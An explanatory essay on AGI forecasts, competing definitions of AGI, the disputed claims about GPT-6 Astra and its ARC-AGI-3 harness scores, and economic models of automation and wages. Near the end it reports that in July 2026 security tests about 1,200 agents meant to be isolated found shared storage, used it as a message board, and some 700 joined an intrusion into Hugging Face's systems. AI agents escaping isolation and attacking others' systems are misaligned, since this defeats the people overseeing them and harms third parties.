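The earlier questions may also have influenced the answers. Respondents in the full-automation group first estimated when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated. They then thought of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated and estimated a date for it. Someone who has just answered 2120 for nursery teachers can hardly answer 2050 for every occupation. The HLMI group got no such reminder of the hard cases, although "every task" includes the hardest parts of a nursery teacher's job. If this explains the difference, the later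 date may be the more carefully considered one.

Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. This difference probably explains at most a small part of the gap. If respondents would give full automation an 80 per cent chance by 2116 assuming science continued, they would need to see about a 38 per cent chance of a disaster preventing it to lower their estimate to 50 per cent.

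Grace and colleagues also asked researchers what fraction of the way to human-level performance their own area had come since they started working in it. Extending that progress at the same rate gave a median of 19 more years, which is closer to the survey's 24 years for HLMI than to its 93 for full automation. This is weak support for the HLMI date, because an area such as computer vision is much narrower than all human work.

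The form of the question had a large effect even when the definition stayed the same. People asked to name the year by which HLMI would have a given probability put a 50 per cent chance 17 years away, while those asked for the probability of HLMI by a given year put it 34 years away.

Sarma and colleagues also attribute the 69-year difference to wording, but they quote a looser definition of HLMI, under which AI has to do most professions as well as a typical person. The definition in the 2023 questionnaire covered every task, which makes the gap much harder to explain.

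AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends a range that draws on both questions, from a 20 per cent chance that automating all tasks or occupations is feasible by 2048 to an 80 per cent chance by 2103. This range summarises the researchers' beliefs better than 2047 alone, but it is too wide to help an investor judge whether a data centre that opens in two years will pay for itself.

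### Surveys of 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers, as well as superforecasters, who have unusually good records of prediction. In April and May 2026 it asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI, by its non-physical definition, exists. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

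The median expert put the conditional chance at 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065. For someone who holds exactly the median views, the overall chance reaches 50 per cent when the conditional chance reaches 62.5 per cent, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. That puts the 50 per cent overall chance in the late 2050s, later than the 2050 date for the conditional chance.

That is later than the 2023 date for HLMI, even though the panel's definition leaves out physical work and allows five times the human cost. But the definition also requires a higher standard of work and a commercial product, and many of the panel's members are not AI researchers, so we cannot tell from the two surveys whether experts have become more or less optimistic. The panel's answers to repeated questions are better evidence of a trend. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the same experts raised their estimate of AI's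 effect on society by 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-level scale, on which electricity is at level 8 and agriculture at level 9.

On average, the experts gave a 35 per cent chance that AI will reach level 9 or 10 by 2040, the closest thing in these surveys to a forecast of transformative AI. Their median figures imply only about a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2039. The comparison is rough because it mixes averages and medians, but it suggests that some experts expect AI to have an effect on the scale of agriculture's before it meets the panel's definition of AGI.

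In an earlier question, from 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists what share of the panel would choose "rapid progress" as the best description of AI at the end of 2030. It reported the average answer, 23 per cent, as the probability of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out that the expected share of panellists is not the same as the probability. A panellist could be certain that progress will be slow and still expect 23 per cent of the panel to call it rapid. The institute later corrected its wording.

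Survey results can depend as much on who answers as on what is asked. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, asked people about their own jobs. Over half of the staff at Anthropic expected AI to be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current work by 2030, compared with 5 per cent of US workers. Some of this difference may reflect the jobs themselves rather than disagreement about AI, since Anthropic's employees mostly work at computers and many American workers do not. But 91 per cent of the staff, compared with 39 per cent of US adults, also expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, which is a question that does not depend on the respondent's job.

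Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that experts, superforecasters and the public had all expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. The panel gave its answers in May, before many forecasters reconsidered their dates in November 2026, as Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

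However, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected HLMI by 2030 had predicted AI progress in 2025 about as well as people who expected it later, so accurate forecasts of the next year do not establish when HLMI will arrive. The two groups mostly agreed about what models would soon be able to do, but disagreed about how much further AI would then have to progress to do every task.

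## Definitions based on ability, and what they say of GPT-6 Astra

Ability-based definitions of AGI do not depend on prices, so an AI cannot stop qualifying because its work has become cheap. But such a definition must still specify which abilities count, which people the AI is compared with and how well it must perform.

### Google DeepMind's levels

In *Levels of AGI*, Morris and colleagues rate an AI on its performance compared with people and on its generality, which is either narrow or general. According to *Defining AI Agents*, an Emerging system equals or somewhat outperforms an unskilled person. A Competent system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an Expert one the 90th and a Virtuoso one the 99th, while a Superhuman one outperforms everyone. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) lists Deep Blue and the Go program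 AlphaGo as Virtuoso but narrow. The general chatbots of the time qualified only as Emerging AGI, according to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025).

A general system's level is the standard it meets across most cognitive tasks, and "most" is as vague here as in OpenAI's charter. Suppose an AI takes ten tests, beats 99 per cent of skilled adults at six and does no better than a beginner at the other four. It is a Virtuoso AGI if "most" means more than half, but only an Emerging one if "most" means nine in ten. Morris and colleagues did not fix a list of tasks either, and they deliberately disregard how a system gets its results.

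*Defining AI Agents* reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to having only two categories of generality. They propose five levels, based on how many tasks an agent masters and how varied those tasks are. Five levels would at least separate a system that handles a third of human tasks from one that only plays Go.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) places the threshold for AGI at the Competent level, but describes that level as matching the median human on most cognitive tasks. This is much easier than matching the median skilled adult, because the median human cannot draft a contract or read an X-ray. Even by this easier standard, the paper calls the models of June 2026 "not yet general enough".

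### A score out of 100

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI with at least as wide a range of mental abilities as a well-educated adult, and at least as much skill in each. They take their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which mental tests people tend to do well or badly on together. Each of ten abilities is worth ten points, and an AI needs all 100 to count as AGI.

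| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The points for each ability come from smaller tests. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, gives two points for deduction, four for induction, two for understanding what other people know, one for planning and one for adapting to an unstated rule. GPT-5 lost two points on induction and the one point for adapting. Anyone can carry out the tests by hand, but there is no fixed set of automatically marked questions, so two examiners may well disagree by a few points.

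Because the total is a simple sum, a high score can hide a serious weakness. An AI with full marks for everything except storing new memories would score 90, yet if it worked as a dental receptionist, each morning it would remember nothing from the day before. This doesn't affect whether an AI counts as AGI, since that takes 100 points, but it makes the total a poor measure of how close an AI is. Requiring 100 points would also rule out some capable people, such as a blind professor, who would lose ten points for visual processing alone.

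The score proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues covers neither physical skill nor specialised know-how that earns money, and they do not offer it as a predictor of automation.

### Efficiency in learning new skills

As Aguilera Briones explains, the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill at tasks that are new to it, rather than as its performance. If one player reaches a given standard at chess after a hundred games and another needs ten million, they are equally skilled, but the first is much better at learning. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests Chollet designed, defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as a system that can learn every skill people can learn, at least as efficiently as they do.

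In the first two versions of the tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The score is the share of puzzles solved. The organisers keep some tasks private so that developers cannot train on them. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97 and 98 per cent on the private tasks of the first version. Each task in the second version was solved by at least two members of the public with no training.

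ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with simple games that come without instructions. A player has to explore, work out how the game behaves, guess the goal and plan a way to reach it. The score depends on both whether the player succeeds and how many actions it takes. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it. If the baseline is 40 actions, a model that completes the level in 80 has learned it less efficiently.

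The games are small and predictable, with definite goals, so they leave out most of what makes learning a job difficult. They also measure only the experience a model needs inside the game, not the enormous amount of text it learned from beforehand.

### Doing without a threshold

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), argue that no level of AI ability will have sudden economic effects, because organisations take a long time to adapt to new technology. Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), object that a vague shared goal hides disagreements about values, and want researchers to pursue more specific goals. Melanie Mitchell, who studies cognition in AI at the Santa Fe Institute, doubts that there is a human standard to meet. She told the radio programme *Science Friday*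 that people have specific kinds of intelligence suited to their surroundings, not general intelligence.

On this view, researchers should measure particular abilities and effects separately and not add them up. However, separate measurements don't give a yes-or-no answer to whether a system is AGI, and commitments such as OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a project close to AGI depend on such an answer.

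### The claims of September 2026

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, Brockman ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (Williams, 2026) reports that Altman had recently called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, Brockman said he thought that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold", but he did not specify his own.

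Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which supplies OpenAI with chips, posted that "AGI has arrived". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the consultancy Forrester. Forrester also criticises Marcus, who helped write the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues but then judged Astra by ten tasks from a bet. Forrester considers several of those tasks closer to superintelligence than to AGI.

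OpenAI's second definition of AGI is "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Rebecca Johnson, a specialist in AI evaluation, asked Williams which humans this refers to and what the systems must be smarter at. Without answers, this definition is even harder to test than the one in OpenAI's charter.

The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed, and found that no single test is generally accepted. The society, which runs a conference and a journal on AGI, also warns against crediting Astra with what other systems have done. For example, a more capable internal model generated OpenAI's proposed proof for the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, Astra's role was to formalise and verify the result.

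### Why Astra has two scores on ARC-AGI-3

Brockman pointed to ARC-AGI-3 as evidence. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent on it, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8 per cent. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with ARC Prize's standard setup and 99.9 per cent with another.

The difference is in the harness, the software that controls which tools a model can use and what it remembers. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record of the game grew too long. The model could still see recent moves and brief notes, but a person given only these would have to work out the rules of the game again at each turn.

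The other harness preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long histories instead of cutting them off. With it, reasoning effort had little effect on Astra's score. Across the six effort levels ARC Prize tested, scores ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent with the standard harness but only from 96.7 to 99.9 per cent with the other. The best run with the other harness also cost less, about $19,000 against $26,000, presumably because the model did not have to repeat earlier reasoning.

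The title of The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* overstates the case. When OpenAI changed the same two settings for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to only 38.3 per cent. The settings let a model use what it has learned but do not supply the solutions, and OpenAI uses them in its ordinary products.

ARC Prize keeps the standard harness because it gives every company's model the same interface and leaves each model to decide what to write down. That makes it the better basis for ranking models. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, compares Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent that GPT-5.6 Sol scored with the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with that harness, which is still a very large rise. The 99.9 per cent score is fairer for comparing Astra with people, because the human testers kept their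 thoughts from one move to the next.

With its reasoning preserved and effort set to the maximum, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48 per cent. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI, but it accepts that Astra has reached human parity by this measure. It does not claim that Astra is AGI, and it believes that a future AGI should also be able to solve the games with the standard harness, a standard Astra does not meet. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Williams he would eat his hat if there were no trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Under ARC Prize's definition, a single such thing would refute a claim to AGI if people could learn it more efficiently than Astra,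 but no finite set of games could prove the claim.

### Astra's level and its score out of 100

Astra is clearly at least Emerging AGI on Google DeepMind's scale, since much weaker chatbots were rated Emerging. Whether it is Competent depends on how it ranks among skilled adults, which most of the published results do not show. OpenAI reports 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and few mathematicians could match that. It also reports 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, which covers professional work. OpenAI's table compares these scores only with those of other models, so 41.4 per cent could be above or below what the median skilled worker would get.

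Under the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, Astra's mathematical ability can't raise its score above GPT-5's, because GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics. The 43 points GPT-5 lacked were mostly for memory, vision, hearing and speed. Astra found every hidden item in texts of up to about 500,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), but that test measures how well a model uses text it has been given. To get marks for storing memories, a model must recall information from an earlier conversation, such as a shopping list.

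Astra can now keep notes during long sessions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and search its earlier work. Brockman told Stratechery that whether a model remembers through a scratchpad or another mechanism is a detail, as long as it can learn and adapt. He is surely right about a shopping list, but this is less obvious for a skill, because a receptionist who had to reread a manual before every phone call would not have learned the job. Hendrycks and colleagues want to test underlying abilities, not ways of compensating for missing ones, which suggests that notes should not count. If they don't, Astra does not meet their definition. If they do, its score is unknown, because the published totals are for GPT-4 and GPT-5.

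### Whether general AI arrived years ago

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and the AI researcher Peter Norvig argued in a 2023 essay that AGI already existed. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that generality is separate from the level of intelligence. The first large language models, for example, were general though barely articulate, whereas a pocket calculator has superhuman ability in a narrow area. Developers trained those models only to predict the next word, but doing that well takes a lot of knowledge about the world, and the models could then do things nobody had trained them to do.

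One objection is that language and reasoning are separable in people, since some patients with brain damage lose the ability to use words but can still do mathematics or play chess. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no such clean separation, so people can ask them to do an open-ended range of things.

Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, thinks a truly intelligent system should not need to read the entire internet. He told Musser it would be more compact than a person and would have read far less. This is a fair criticism of how much text models need to learn from, which ARC-AGI-3 does not measure. But Bach is asking for more than human-level ability, because a system that learned as much as a person from far less reading would learn better than people do.

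Goertzel has used Astra and finds that it does only what he could do himself, but faster. On its own, that is almost an argument for calling Astra human-level. His stronger objection is that it lacks a creative spark. But Astra helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, improving on the previous best bound of 240. That is new mathematics, though one result in one field doesn't establish creativity in general.

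### Yes, no or undecided

Before Astra's release, Aguilera Briones tested the claim that AI systems were already AGI because they outperformed a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, he found that the claim held only if AGI meant performance on such tasks. It did not hold under the definitions of DeepMind, Hendrycks and colleagues, or Chollet. With Astra's results the answers are less uniform:

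| Definition | Requirement | Is Astra AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | An open-ended range of abilities, at any level | Yes, and so were earlier models |
| DeepMind's Emerging AGI | Unskilled human level on most tasks | Yes |
| DeepMind's Competent AGI | Median skilled adult on most tasks | Undecided |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | All 100 points | No if notes do not count as memory, otherwise undecided |
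| ARC Prize | Any human skill, with human efficiency | No with the standard harness, otherwise undecided |
| Narayanan and Kapoor, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues | No threshold | No verdict |

Astra clearly meets only two of the definitions, and models released years earlier would also have met them, so these definitions cannot support a claim that Astra began a new era. The strongest evidence of a change is the rise in scores on ARC-AGI-3.

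OpenAI decided how to release Astra without settling these questions. Under its safety rules, a model reaches the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Fried reports that OpenAI slowed the release to add safety tests after finding that Astra could reach that threshold, and restricted its most powerful cyber abilities to a small group of trusted testers.

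## Why automating most tasks is not automating most labour

If "most" in OpenAI's definition of AGI means more than half, an AI that outperformed people at just over half of paid work would qualify. The work it could not do would largely determine how much more the economy could produce. A dental practice with a free and faultless AI receptionist still needs a dentist for every filling, so it cannot treat many more patients than before.

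### The task model

Economists usually analyse automation with a task model, in which output depends on many tasks and either people or machines can do each one. A standard way to combine the tasks is the constant-elasticity formula:

Y = (w₁X₁^ρ + w₂X₂^ρ + … + wₙXₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is total output and n is the number of tasks. X₁ is the amount of the first task that people and machines complete in total, X₂ the amount of the second, and so on. The weights w₁ to wₙ add up to 1 and reflect how much each task matters. ρ (rho), which is always below 1, sets how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Economists often convert it into the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ), which is zero when tasks cannot replace one another at all and rises as they become more interchangeable.

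When the elasticity is below 1, the tasks are complementary, meaning that they need one another and the slowest limits total output. Suppose an economy has two tasks of equal weight, and a machine supplies 100 times as much of one while the amount of the other stays the same:

| Elasticity | ρ | Output compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 30 times |
| 1 | 0 | 10 times |
| 0.5 | −1 | 2 times |
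| 0 | minus infinity | No change |

With an elasticity of 0.5, an unlimited supply of the first task would only double output. The right value for a whole economy is uncertain, but it probably rises with time, because a firm that depends on a slow task now may redesign its product within ten years to avoid it.

### Why the last tasks are worth so much

In the limiting case the elasticity is zero, so every unit of output needs a fixed amount of every task. Let s be the share of working time that the automated tasks used to take, and k the speed-up, so that these tasks now take 1/k of their former working time. Output per hour of work then rises by this factor:

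gain = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

The denominator is the time a unit of output now takes, which is 1 − s for the tasks nobody has automated plus s/k for the rest. Computer scientists call this formula Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it speeds up.

| Share of work automated | Gain if k = 100 | Gain if k is unlimited |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 9.2 | 10 |
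| 99% | 50 | 100 |
| 100% | 100 | No limit |

With k at 100, automating the first 90 per cent of work adds about eight times the original output. The next nine percentage points add 41 times the original, and the final point adds another 50. Faster machines can't make up for the tasks that aren't automated, because at 90 per cent automation even an infinitely fast machine would raise total output only from 9.2 to 10 times the original. An AI that could do just over half of all work would roughly double output, which would be an enormous change but far short of a fiftyfold increase.

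The formula assumes that workers can move to the remaining tasks. Suppose AI takes over the work of 90 people in a firm of 100. To produce 9.2 times as much with all 100 still employed, about 92 of them must do the tasks that ten did before, while the other eight look after the automated work. If none of the 90 can learn the remaining tasks, the original ten still limit output. The firm then produces the same amount as before with about 11 workers, and the other 89 lose their jobs.

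The ninefold gain also requires customers who want nine times as much output, and the figure leaves out the cost of running the machines. But the formula assumes fixed proportions, so it underestimates the gain wherever a firm can work around a slow task.

Automating most tasks can also leave most jobs in need of a person, because each job bundles several tasks. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, assume that a job needs a person as long as any of its core tasks does. If every job had ten core tasks, and AI had an independent 90 per cent chance of being able to do each one, only about 35 per cent of jobs would be fully automatable (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). If the chance were 99 per cent, about 90 per cent of jobs would be. Total labour income can then shrink because fewer jobs are left, even if average pay in those jobs holds steady or rises.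 Employers could also merge what remains of several jobs into one, so employment might fall well before any whole job was automatable.

### Acemoglu's calculation of small gains

The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu used the task model to estimate AI's effect over ten years in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), published a few months before he won the Nobel prize in economics. The estimate is a product of four numbers:

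| Input | Value | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the wage bill in tasks that AI could affect | 20% | A 2023 study of language models |
| Share of those tasks worth automating within ten years | 23% | A study of computer vision |
| Saving in labour costs on each task | 27% | Two experiments with AI assistants |
| Labour's share of the cost of such tasks | 57% | Industry data |

Multiplying these four numbers, 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57, gives about 0.7 per cent. This is the estimated rise over the whole decade in total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given quantities of labour and capital. Acemoglu then lowered the estimate to about 0.55 per cent because he expected later tasks to be harder for AI than those in the experiments. He was still giving that figure in June 2026, according to *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse* (Lichtenberg,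 2026).

At least two of these inputs are now out of date because AI has improved. The 20 per cent figure came from judgements about 2023 text models, which could not operate a computer for hours at a time. The 27 per cent figure is the average of a 14 per cent gain for customer-support staff and a 40 per cent time saving for writers, all of whom did the work themselves with an assistant's help. An agent that does the whole task can save much more. In the invented dental practice, the AI service cut the cost of calls and forms by 71 per cent, from $560 to $160 a week.

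The 23 per cent figure is partly out of date because it came from vision systems that engineers had to build separately for each employer, whereas a general model spreads its development cost over all its customers. But the figure also reflects how long firms take to find automation worthwhile, which a more capable model does not necessarily shorten. The 57 per cent figure describes the cost of work before AI, so later models do not change it.

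If half of the wage bill were in tasks AI could affect, half of those were worth automating and the saving were 60 per cent, the same multiplication would give about 8.6 per cent over ten years. That is twelve times Acemoglu's first result but still less than 1 per cent a year. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) keeps Acemoglu's framework but allows for more occupations and larger effects within them. By March 2026, the economist Alex Imas saw signs of AI gains in aggregate data (*What is the impact of AI on productivity?*).

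The structure of this calculation rules out explosive growth for any plausible inputs. It uses Hulten's theorem, an approximation for small changes, to add up savings on existing tasks. It leaves out both AI that speeds up scientific discovery and the possibility that machines end up doing everything. The method is therefore reasonable for estimating the next few years but poorly suited to judging what full automation of labour would do.

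### Growth when machines can do every task

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, presents a model in which machines can keep taking over tasks forever while growth stays at its ordinary pace. Each automated task becomes cheap and accounts for less of total spending, while the tasks that still need people account for more.

Once machines can do every task, including making more machines, the number of people no longer limits output. Suppose each dollar's worth of machines produces 40 cents of output a year, the economy reinvests half of that output in new machines, and 5 per cent of machines wear out each year. The stock of machines then grows by 15 per cent a year (0.40 × 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.15), and so does output. If the economy still needed people for some essential task, the extra machines would soon be idle. If AI also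 does the research that makes machines more productive, the growth rate itself rises. Under some assumptions, output in the model by Aghion and colleagues becomes infinite by a definite date, which is impossible in a physical economy.

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh rank tasks by how much compute is needed to perform them. In their model, if there is a most difficult task, automation eventually reaches it, and wages rise for a while and then collapse. If there are always enough harder tasks for people to move to, wages can keep rising. The disagreement about wages is therefore partly about whether there is a limit to how difficult human work can get.

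In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the case that AI could make the economy grow about ten times as fast as it does today. Their main argument is that a human population takes decades to grow, but a company can copy an AI worker as fast as it can buy chips. They considered nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and thought most were unlikely to be decisive. They still concluded only that explosive growth was plausible if AI could replace human labour broadly, and that high confidence was unwarranted.

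Automation also requires savings to pay for new machines, which took half of all output in the example above. Edhan and Hellman point out that rapid automation could undermine its own funding, because workers provide part of an economy's savings and automation may reduce their wages. Automation becomes self-sustaining only when the owners of machines and AI save enough to fund the next round of investment.

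### What wages become in Restrepo's model

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes that computers can do all economically valuable work, given enough compute. Wages still do not fall to zero, because compute is scarce and has other uses. If it takes $8 of compute to do an hour of a bookkeeper's work, a firm will pay a bookkeeper up to $8 an hour, since hiring one frees that much compute for something else, but it won't pay more, however large the economy becomes.

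Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which does not have to. Energy production is probably bottleneck work, and live theatre is probably supplementary. As compute grows without limit, machines come to do every kind of bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it alongside them. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human, but only because it pays too little to be worth the compute.

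Labour's share of income therefore tends to zero. If wages total $60 and compute earns $40, labour gets 60 per cent. If compute then grows a hundredfold, it earns $4,000 while wages are still about $60, or 1.5 per cent of the total. That point could be distant. Restrepo cites estimates of 10²¹ operations a second for all the world's computers and between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ for one human brain. By those figures, the computers matched between a thousand and a hundred thousand brains, compared with a world population of eight billion. Data centres have expanded since the estimate, and AI may not need as much compute as a brain to do the same work, but the gap is very large.

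Restrepo also argues that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. If they were lower, a group of workers could withdraw into a zone without AI and produce what they used to. This proof assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. But almost all work also needs some land and electricity, and workers in such a zone would have to outbid data centres for both. Restrepo acknowledges this exception but expects it to be limited, because AGI would also help to expand the supply of energy and usable land. Even if total wages don't fall, an individual worker's pay can collapse. This is most likely if compute is plentiful and each new AI ability arrives suddenly, because the worker then loses the premium for a scarce skill all at once. If compute is the constraint, automation spreads gradually and wages don't jump.

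Output in this model grows at the same rate as compute, or at a multiple of that rate if AI also does research. Growth does not become explosive, mainly because Restrepo treats the growth of compute as given from outside the model. In Aghion and colleagues' model, output from machines can be invested in more machines, so faster output growth leads to faster growth in machines. Whether full automation brings steady or explosive growth depends partly on how far extra output can speed up the building of chips, data centres and power stations.

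### The cost of checking

The speed-up formula has no separate term for checking, but a person who checks AI output is still doing part of the work. Suppose the AI takes no time, and a person spends six minutes checking each hour of work it replaces. Then k is 10 instead of 100, and automating 99 per cent of work raises output about ninefold instead of fiftyfold. Even if AI could do every task, output would rise only tenfold. A company that plans to have people check everything is therefore not planning to automate all labour.

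*Some Simple Economics of AGI* distinguishes the cost of automating a task, which falls as compute and data accumulate, from the cost of verifying the result, which depends on human time and on how long mistakes take to show up. An error in a restaurant booking is obvious by the evening, but one in the design of a bridge may take 20 years to appear. When checking is too expensive, a firm may find it profitable to skip it while other people bear much of the risk. Measured output then rises while undetected errors accumulate.

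Automation may also reduce the number of people able to check AI output. Lawyers learn to spot a bad contract by drafting ordinary ones for several years. If firms give that junior work to AI, they save money now but will have fewer experienced lawyers later, when there is more AI output to review. The paper proposes intensive practice on simulated cases to replace the lost apprenticeship, along with better monitoring tools and rules that make companies liable for what their agents do.

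### Minimal AGI and the limits of coordination

Economic models usually assume that workers can combine their efforts. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) drops that assumption and separates competence, which is skill at particular tasks, from coordination, which is how well an agent works with others. All three authors work at Google DeepMind, and Legg suggested the term "artificial general intelligence" to Goertzel.

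Their example economy has 14 people. Six coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, six writers score 1 at coding and 9 at writing, and two coordinators score 1 at both but are good at helping others work together. Competence is calculated with the formula above, with ρ at −1, so weakness at either task greatly reduces it. A coder working alone has a competence of 1.8, but a team with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 at each task and has a competence of 5. An AI that scored 3 at both tasks would be more competent than each of these people but less competent than the team. A test that compares one model with one person can therefore overstate how close AI is to replacing an organisation.

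Imas and colleagues define "minimal AGI" as AI that at least matches the average person working alone in competence and coordination. Such AI does not beat the best person at every task, and teams of it still become less efficient beyond a certain size. This standard is much lower than full automation of labour and does not require AI to do any particular share of paid work.

In the example, where running one copy of the AI costs 1, the arrival of minimal AGI cuts the wages of coders and writers by 30 per cent, from 4.15 to 2.90, and those of coordinators by 46 per cent, from 2.41 to 1.30. Yet all 14 people keep their jobs. Firms can add AI copies without limit, which pushes the price of output down to the cost of producing it with AI. People lose the premium they earned by being scarce, but they stay because their alternative is worth only 0.25.

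Imas wrote in November 2026 that AI's impact "will likely show up in wages before market structure or employment". The paper is more cautious and presents its results as scenarios that depend on the model's assumptions. Wages cannot fall first where contracts or minimum wages hold them up, so employers there would be more likely to hire fewer people. The studies of junior workers that the paper cites do not clearly support the prediction that wages fall first, since they report employment falls of 7.7 to 19 per cent in exposed occupations and a 4.2 per cent fall in starting wages.

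Employment can also drop abruptly in the model. When Imas and colleagues raise the value of people's alternative to 1 and gradually improve AI's coordination, firms made up only of AI eventually become cheaper than human ones. At that point, a slight improvement in the AI reduces the number of employed coders and writers from twelve to zero.

Coordination also determines how large a firm can usefully become. A larger firm can divide its work more finely, but its members spend more time in meetings and lose information whenever they hand work over. In the example, the most productive size is 1.75/(1 − c) − 1 workers, where c is the firm's average coordination score:

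| Coordination score | Most productive size |
|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 |
| 0.95 | 34 |
| 0.99 | 174 |
| Above 1 | No upper limit |

When this value is above 1, each added agent makes the others more productive, and a single AI firm could end up supplying almost all of a large market. Imas and colleagues expect regulation, competition and capacity shortages to prevent this.

Current agents appear to be well below that threshold. Imas and colleagues cite a 2026 estimate by Ord that output grows with the number of agents raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68, so a hundred agents would produce only 9 to 23 times as much as one. The estimate leaves out the value of finishing sooner, which is often the reason for using many agents. They also cite failure rates of 41 to 87 per cent for teams of agents, but these come from a study of early 2025 and are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. More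 recently, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown attributed less than a tenth of recent breakthroughs to cooperation among agents, and the rest to single agents working for longer.

One of the paper's examples of poor coordination also shows that agents can coordinate. During security tests in July 2026, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a shared storage area and turned it into a message board. About 700 of them then joined an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They acted on false beliefs about their tests and failed to do their assigned work, but they organised the intrusion without instructions. Part of the problem is therefore getting agents to coordinate for the right purpose.

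### Whether AI could learn to check and coordinate

Checking and coordinating are also tasks, so a sufficiently capable AI might take them over and remove both limits. The case is fairly strong for coordination. People have different aims, forget things and cannot pass on everything they know. Copies of one model have the same training and can hand over an entire working record instead of a summary, and developers can try to give them a common goal. Imas and colleagues treat whether and when AI will cross the threshold as an open empirical question.

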